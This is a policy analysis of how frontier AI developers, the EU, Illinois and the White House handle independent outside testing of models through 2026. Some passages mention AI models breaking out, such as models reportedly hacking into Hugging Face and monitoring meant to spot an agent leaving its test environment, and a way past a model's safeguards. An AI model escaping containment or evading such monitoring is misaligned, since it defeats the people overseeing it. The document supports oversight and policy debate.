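By late November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Much of the growth came from organisations that don't build frontier models. Ten of the newcomers in 2026 were French, including RATP, the Paris public transport operator. Of the first 16 companies to make the Seoul commitments, six have filed a report: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, Mistral and xAI have not. They hadn't promised to file, but the public has one less source on how they test.

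The reports that do exist can be uninformative. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the question about outside expertise by referring readers to a section of the company's website, and it answers most of the other questions on testing in the same way. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* lists "external collaborations" among its evaluation methods, a phrase too broad to show how extensive the outside work was.

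Anthropic's use of links is not necessarily evasive. Wang and colleagues praised the company for keeping a public page that matches its actions to each commitment, and they gave it the point for publishing red-teaming results. But a company can rewrite a web page after filing its report, which Bogen and colleagues point out makes it hard to follow changes over time or compare companies. They found that larger firms with a lot of published material tended to rely most on links. They put Anthropic's report at 10 pages and Microsoft's at 60.

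Analysts have learned little about independent testing from the reports. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarises the first 20, describes red-teaming as common, but none of its ten main findings covers whether independent outsiders did any of it. Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports and found that organisations described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave figures showing how well the programmes worked. Most also failed to separate current practices from plans.

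The form is partly responsible. Many of its questions ask whether an organisation does something, which encourages a general yes. Organisations could also choose whether to write about particular models or the whole company. Thirteen of the 24 described company-wide practices, ten mixed the two, and only one concentrated on specific models. Readers usually can't find out whether outsiders tested a particular model before its launch.

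Bogen and colleagues suggest that reports state whether anyone independent has audited any part of them, who did it, when, and what they found. This would help because the OECD does not check reports before publishing them. It asked for new reports under its revised scheme by 1 September 2026 so that it could include them in its next review.

The participants strongly oppose any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. This would be a good objection to ranking companies by how alarming their test results were, since a company that looked hard for problems would come out worse than one that didn't look. It is less convincing against a score for disclosure. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, a company earned the same point for publishing a bad result as a good one, and the companies that lost points were those that published nothing.

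### How safety frameworks answer "how, if at all"

Companies agreed in paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments to explain how, if at all, they involve outsiders. In its safety framework, a company could firmly commit to outside tests of every major model and set out what the testers would get. Or it could promise such tests only when it thinks they are warranted, or when a suitable tester is available. Either approach would satisfy paragraph VIII, as would a plain statement that the company uses no outsiders. A framework that doesn't mention the subject would not, unless the company explains itself somewhere else.

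*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' frameworks in detail, including on whether third parties repeat the tests of a company's protective measures. One framework got 10% on that point. It promised testing by internal security teams, "supplemented by external experts, to identify weaknesses", but did not specify what expertise the outsiders need, what methods they use or how much of the work they do. The promise also applies only to the measures for keeping the model contained. The assessment found no equivalent promise for the safeguards on the released product, which stop ordinary customers from getting dangerous help.

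The same framework scored 25% for sharing its evaluation results. The company had promised to publish a document with each new model, but only on the model's "performance on public benchmarks". If an outside expert found a serious weakness in the company's defences, this promise would not require the company to tell the public.

These low marks don't show that the company broke its Seoul commitments. The assessment holds frameworks to a stricter standard, under which outside evaluations should be independent and the company should notify the authorities when a model crosses a danger threshold. Paragraph VIII asks only for an explanation, and the company had given one, though a very brief one, for at least part of its testing, so it can reasonably claim to have kept its word.

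Written policies can also understate what companies do. OpenAI's phrase "external collaborations" doesn't indicate that METR spent three weeks testing GPT-5. An outside test promised in a framework may also never take place. To find out what happened with a particular model, the public has to rely on its system card or the testers.

### Which companies name their testers?

OpenAI has published the most detail on outside testing, though not in every case. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI reported the results of external red-teaming for all the dangers on the White House list in its o1 system card. It has also disclosed how long METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio had access to some later models.

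Anthropic has named testers even when the result reflected poorly on its process, as with Apollo Research's rushed testing of Claude Opus 4.6. Google was less open about who tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

METR reviewed the agents that four companies were using internally in early 2026. The review is probably the best public example of a private outside group testing several rival developers and reporting on all of them.

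Such access is still unusual. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. Even when a developer grants deeper access, the public may learn little from it. If a system card names a tester that publishes nothing, an outsider can't tell whether the tester found nothing, ran out of time or lacked permission to speak. Brundage and colleagues note that public documents rarely show whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding.

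This uncertainty matters more as companies rely on outside test results. Charnock and colleagues report that frontier developers increasingly use these results to judge whether a model is safe to deploy, but typically give the evaluators limited access, information and time. A respected evaluator's name in a system card can then give a launch more credibility than the test justifies. For example, the evaluator may have spent a week testing for one danger, while a casual reader takes the name as approval of the whole model.

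The most recent broad comparison also puts OpenAI ahead on outside testing. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), outside reviewers ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing". Anthropic had the highest grade overall. The two companies had also led Wang and colleagues' scores 18 months earlier. But both comparisons reward openness, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The index's reviewers attributed Anthropic's overall lead partly to its relatively strong transparency.

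The Future of Life Institute's index gave failing grades to xAI, Mistral and China's DeepSeek. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The index also covers matters such as governance and research, so a failing overall grade doesn't prove that a company used no outside testers. xAI and Mistral made the Seoul commitments but not the White House pledges, and neither filed a Hiroshima report, so the public has fewer places to look for evidence that outsiders have tested their models.

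### Is it unsafe to say more?

Companies can offer a serious reason for saying little about test results, since the details could help the people the tests were meant to guard against. An attacker could use even a score alone to choose which model to try. UK AISI also kept its 2024 biology findings private, even though it had no product to protect.

Companies also have reasons to be careful about naming their outside testers. A group that can use a model without its safeguards is an attractive target for hackers, and some experts may not want the public to know that they work on biological weapons. Wang and colleagues add that a company may not be allowed to disclose information it has shared with a government or another company.

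OpenAI published the results of external red-teaming on o1, including on dangerous subjects, and Anthropic has also published red-teaming results. METR, Apollo and SecureBio are publicly known to test frontier models. If OpenAI and Anthropic can identify at least some of their testers and summarise what they found, other developers need a more specific reason than this defence to refuse.

Security is therefore a good reason to withhold prompts, working attacks and detailed biology results, but a much weaker reason to withhold an organisation's name, the dates of its work, the access it had or its overall conclusion. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about disclosure in general, arguing that companies could probably release some more information without harming their security or business. If an individual expert needs anonymity, a company could still give the expert's field and the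 length of the test.

Some companies may have kept quiet about outside testing more from fear of embarrassment than from concern about security. Once a company names a tester, journalists can ask that tester how much time it had and whether it was satisfied. A small developer may also have nobody free to write up what its testers did, though a basic account needn't take long. IBM, for instance, could have answered much of the criticism with a paragraph on how the other company tested Granite, without publishing any dangerous prompts.

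## Have later rules and pledges settled who must test, when and how?

Later rules and pledges have only partly settled what the four voluntary texts left open: who the outside tester should be, when and on what terms they should test, and what the government has to do about it. Governments have returned to these questions several times since 2023, and the European Union has gone furthest towards answering them.

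| Instrument | Legal force | Who tests or audits | When | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, October 2023 | Binding until January 2025 | The company, if anyone | During development | Receives the results |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act binds, but companies choose whether to sign the code | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Before and after release | May evaluate models itself |
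| Illinois law | Binding | Independent auditors | Every year from 2028 | Makes the audits compulsory |
| US order, June 2026 | Voluntary for companies | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release to "trusted partners" | Sets a classified benchmark and decides which models meet it |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | An independent auditor or evaluator | No date | Nothing |

### A duty to report, 2023 to 2025

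On 30 October 2023, three months after the first companies made their White House pledge, President Biden signed an executive order that made part of that pledge mandatory. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies developing very large models had to tell the federal government about their training runs, their protection of the model weights, and their red-teaming results. NIST was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and self-replication.

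This duty required companies to report test results but not to run tests. During that first period, a company that had checked whether its model could help make a biological weapon had to give the government the results, but one that had never checked had nothing to report. Neither company had to involve an outsider. The government could now see companies' test results, but the companies were still assessing their own models.

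The duty also applied to few models. Biden set a provisional threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Probably few, if any, general-purpose models released while the order was in force had reached the higher threshold. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The duty had lasted less than 15 months, and the voluntary pledge it was supposed to reinforce is still in place, at least on paper.

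### What Europe requires of outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. The binding articles do not require outsiders to take part. That requirement is in the code of practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they meet the Act's obligations. A company that refuses to sign must still show in another way that it meets them.

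Signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model for serious risks before it goes on the market, in addition to doing their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment. This would normally cover a cheaper, weaker version of an existing flagship, but a new flagship with new abilities is unlikely to qualify. The second is when the company looked for qualified evaluators early on, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then treat the missing test as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

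The second exception is more worrying because the company judges who is qualified, and a company that asked for a rare enough mix of skills might well find nobody. But it is much tighter than the Seoul phrase "as appropriate", because the company has to search for an outside evaluator and justify the lack of one to the EU's AI Office.

The code also covers terms that none of the four voluntary texts addressed. After release, signatories give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to sue or block evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings, if the evaluators follow certain rules. The virologists who wanted a helpful-only model and protection from lawsuits would get both if the company accepted them as evaluators.

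The company still chooses the evaluators for the pre-release test, so they are not fully independent in the sense used here. The code also applies only to companies that sign it. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains these provisions.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself. It can do so if it can't tell from a company's documents whether the company is complying with the Act, or to investigate a serious risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientists. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and can demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

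At Bletchley, governments accepted a role in testing without gaining any right to access models. The Commission now has a right to access models for testing, but it may choose not to use this power, which mainly covers models already on the European market. The power does not guarantee the Commission access to an American model before launch. Four months is also too short to tell how well it works.

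### Annual audits in Illinois

The firmest US rule on outside scrutiny is an Illinois law, SB 315, enacted in July 2026. It will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that no other state had required such audits.

A yearly audit makes outside scrutiny regular, which the voluntary texts never did, but it can't replace a test before each launch. Anthropic was releasing models every month or two in early 2026, so it could release several between audits. How much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditors can see, and the four assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues are meant to grade that access.

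The law could also be blocked or overridden before 2028. In December 2025 Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state regulation of AI, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's analysis of his later order on frontier models. Members of Congress have also tried to override state AI laws, so far without success.

### A classified test of hacking ability

By spring 2026 even some of Trump's officials were discussing compulsory review. Kevin Hassett, who led the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to the law and policy journal Just Security. Trump was due to sign an order in May but withdrew it hours before the ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the May draft would have given the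 government 90 days with a model; the version Trump signed on 2 June allows 30 days.

The order is number 14409, and its full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3, on frontier models, sets up a process with several steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at hacking, and set a threshold on it.
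2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines whether a model should count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this while the model is still under development.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

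In the order, the 30 days in the third step run up to when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", not to public release, as press reports often say. If a company planned to give a model to power companies on 1 October and to the public on 15 October, the government could have it from 1 September, about six weeks before the public. The order is unclear about when the period should end if there is no early release to partners.

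Thirty days is also the maximum, so a company that hands over its model two days ahead is still taking part. Thirty days is about 21 business days, so the longest review in the American order is about as long as the shortest that the EU's code treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

The order is much clearer than the pledges of 2023 and 2024 about who does the testing and at what stage. It is also narrower, because only hacking ability counts towards the designation. A model that was mediocre at hacking but gave expert help with a biological virus would not qualify, whereas the White House companies had promised to test for both dangers. The order does not mention CAISI, which already had agreements to test models from five developers, although the head of its parent body, NIST, is among the officials to be consulted.

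The order contains few terms that help testers. Access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, which all mainly protect the developer. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they have no duty to publish anything or to test a model that a company offers. The order does not specify what should happen if a model turns out to be dangerous.

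PPC Land argues that the logic of Trump's approach is identical to that of Biden's order, since both give the government a view of powerful models before the public gets them. The two share that aim, but their methods are nearly opposite. Biden required companies to report their own test results and did not ask for the models, while Trump asks for the models on a voluntary basis.

### Who checks the NSA?

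Keeping the benchmark secret prevents developers from training their models on the government's hacking tasks, and may keep attackers from learning about unrepaired weaknesses. But it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tasks measure the right thing. Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public can't comment on the criteria, though it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard. The firm also doubts that foreign developers would be comfortable submitting models to an American intelligence agency.

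The same official also plays a large part in setting the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this weakens the whole scheme, because nobody with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as outside assessors. They have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict work for other clients, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

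This is a sensible way to get a second opinion on classified work, but the process wouldn't be fully independent, because these centres depend on federal sponsors and already work with the agencies whose judgement they would be checking. Although they would be well placed to notice technical errors, they might be less willing to tell the public about political ones.

### Is the framework still secret?

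The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework under which companies would share their models. On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been finished on time but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with a group of companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had no plan to release the framework and that the order did not require its release.

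Even the companies have no copy of the final version. They had seen a draft and sent back changes, but officials at the August meeting did not let them scan or photograph the document, so they are working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

The public's information comes from people who were briefed. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. This differs somewhat from the order, which uses hacking ability as the test and does not exempt open models. The reported definition may be broader in one way, since a biological danger is also a national security risk, but Nolan found that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined. In September, one source described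 the government's approach to defining a new frontier model as "you know what I mean".

Two of the reported terms address problems with earlier testing. Officials told companies to submit versions as close to launch-ready as possible, which should narrow the gap between the model that testers examine and the one the public gets, but also leaves less time to fix anything they find. During the review, a company that chose to take part would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it, and limit its own employees' access for up to a month. If the reports are right, the framework does more about internal use than any of the four voluntary texts.

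Axios found that the framework had no process for reporting incidents to the public, even though officials completed it shortly after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

The White House has apparently still not published the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found on 10 September that it was unreleased, and Conner confirmed on 13 October that this was still the case. The administration has also declined to give key documents about the framework to the non-profit that sued for them.

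Critics on the left and the right have objected to the secrecy of the White House AI framework. More than two dozen groups from both sides asked for the text (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). A month later, two Democratic senators demanded answers about the industry's influence on it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public would not learn the criteria or the reasoning behind any result. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t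 publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

Trump had classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In September an official statement said only that the White House was still working with the industry on implementation.

Security is a good reason to hide the benchmark, but not to hide how many days a review lasts, which kinds of model it covers or which office runs it. Attackers gain little from knowing those things, while a smaller developer that did not take part in the talks can't plan for a review whose rules it has never seen.

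### How voluntary is it?

Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 followed ten days later, which the Center for American Progress calls a stark contradiction.

Restricting a model through export controls contradicts the spirit of the order more than its wording. The drafters wrote that the section does not *authorise* a licensing scheme, but they did not forbid the government to restrict a model under another law, such as the one behind export controls. The licensing clause therefore protects companies much less than it first appears to.

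OpenAI seems to have drawn that conclusion. It limited the launch of GPT-5.6 as the government asked, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". In July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. It is odd for a company to need such approval under a voluntary system. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it had been discussing its plans with the government for some time, but it had also just seen a rival lose its customers overnight.

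Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action against Anthropic "the worst version" of licensing. By its account, the government acted after the model's release, apparently because Amazon had reported a way past its safeguards, and without any agreed threshold or formal test. The June order could eventually supply both, but until the administration explains how they work, a company has no good way of knowing what would keep its model on the market.

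### Four layers and a signature

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump posted the document online. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

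Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of the text, going through it clause by clause. The companies declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and accept "four layers of controls and audits". In the first layer, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. In the second, an internal team checks that these controls work. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator does the same. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

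The third layer is the one that matters for outside testing, and it differs from what the first seven companies promised in July 2023.

| | White House pledge, July 2023 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders examine | The model, by attacking it | Whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work |
| Who they are | "Independent domain experts", among others | An independent auditor or evaluator |
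| Stage | Major public releases | No date for the outside assessment, but the controls cover training and deployment |
| Who receives the findings | The public, through the company's reports | A committee of the board |
| What follows from a bad result | Nothing specified | The committee ensures that the company fixes it |
| Role for the government as tester | None | None |

The accord is better on some points. It makes outside checking of a company's controls a commitment in its own right, whereas the Seoul companies had only agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders check that they follow their safety frameworks. An outsider who attacks a model before launch learns little about what the company does with it in private, and by 2026 several of the worst incidents had happened during companies' own tests. An auditor checking controls could examine whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitoring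 would spot an agent leaving its test environment.

But a company could keep this commitment without letting any outsider test a model. The auditor might read logs, interview staff and report that the monitoring ran as designed, without ever finding out whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The accord also does not define "independent." By the published accounts, it does not settle who picks the auditor, what the auditor can see, how often the auditor visits or whether the auditor may publish. It also does not provide for the redacted public report that Brundage and colleagues wanted alongside the one for the board.

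The lists of companies differ too. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection made the 2023 pledge but did not sign the accord, while xAI signed only the accord.

Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Asked about misuse of the technology, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that could most plausibly act on the accord. If breaking a public pledge can count as deceiving consumers, as Kelley Drye argued in 2023, the accord is a rather good candidate for such a case, because six chief executives and senior officers signed it in person. It is unclear whether the FTC would bring that case against companies the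 president had just praised.

Amodei told reporters that the pledge was only "a start", and Zuckerberg said much the same. But David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as complete and said the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The text is slightly closer to Amodei's view, because the signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

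### Should outside testing be compulsory?

One argument for a legal duty is that companies now decide whether outsiders can test their models and for how long. Anthropic could withhold Mythos 5.1 from British testers without breaking any published promise, and testers who want to be invited back have a reason not to complain about a three-day test. Competition also discourages longer tests, because a company that gives outsiders an extra month falls a month behind its rivals, even if all of them would prefer longer tests. A common duty would remove that disadvantage. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks that only liability, regulation and a change in these "race dynamics" will reduce the risks.

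Just Security's article argues that a workable compulsory system needs a way to measure when a model has become dangerous, which is the hard part to build. The June order creates such a measure for hacking, but the administration chose not to require anyone to use it.

The defenders of flexible agreements have some good points. Testing methods change quickly, and a numerical threshold written into law can become outdated. Biden's main computing threshold covered few released models, and it would have missed a smaller model that was unusually good at hacking. Voluntary agreements have also given governments deep access. CAISI receives models with their safeguards removed, which companies might share less readily with a body that could punish them for the results. Delay is also a disadvantage if competitors abroad face none, which worried the people who got the May draft withdrawn.

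The testers' capacity is a harder problem for supporters of mandatory testing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposal to require a CAISI evaluation before each release. CAISI could not block a release, and the company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allowed. With about $15 million a year, the agency could build up a backlog and miss its deadlines, allowing models to be released untested. If companies instead had to wait until the agency was ready, an underfunded office could hold up the industry.

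Some critics worry more about the government than about the companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. The left-leaning Center for American Progress fears that a president could hold back one company's model while allowing a competitor's, or give his own party early access before an election. Neither offers evidence that this has happened. Legislation could address this concern, because a statute can bind officials as well as companies. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to come with public disclosure, a right to go to court, and a way for Congress to override it, none of which a company gets when it gives in to an informal request.

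A second article in Just Security argues that Trump could not have created a compulsory scheme alone, because he would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and the courts would quickly have stopped him otherwise. One bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would establish federal oversight of frontier AI. Representative Jay Obernolte drafted it in July, and its full name includes "Independent Evaluation". Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan told Nolan that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Trump still opposes federal legislation, and Duball describes Congress as at an impasse.

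The federal framework may become less voluntary in practice even without a new law. Ropes & Gray expect that if most large developers join, it could become the standard of care, meaning what a court or customer expects of a reasonable company. A developer that skipped the review and then caused harm might have to explain why it skipped it. But this would be a slow and uncertain way to create a duty, and a strange one while the standard itself is secret.

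On balance, the case for a limited duty is stronger. The best arguments for flexibility are about methods, such as which tests to run, on what version, and how to score them. Experts can settle these in guidance they revise every year, as Europe has tried to do by putting the details in a code and the basic obligation in the Act. The same arguments are much weaker against requiring a qualified outsider to test each new frontier model before release, or requiring the company to publish who the tester was and how long they had. A company can meet both requirements whatever the state of the science.

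Someone would still have to pay for the testers. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the United States has only about five frontier developers, so a government-run service could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from nothing. A government service would suit the classified dangers, but it would also put testing under an administration that has stopped CAISI from publishing its results. A law would therefore need to protect the testers' right to report as well as their right to test.
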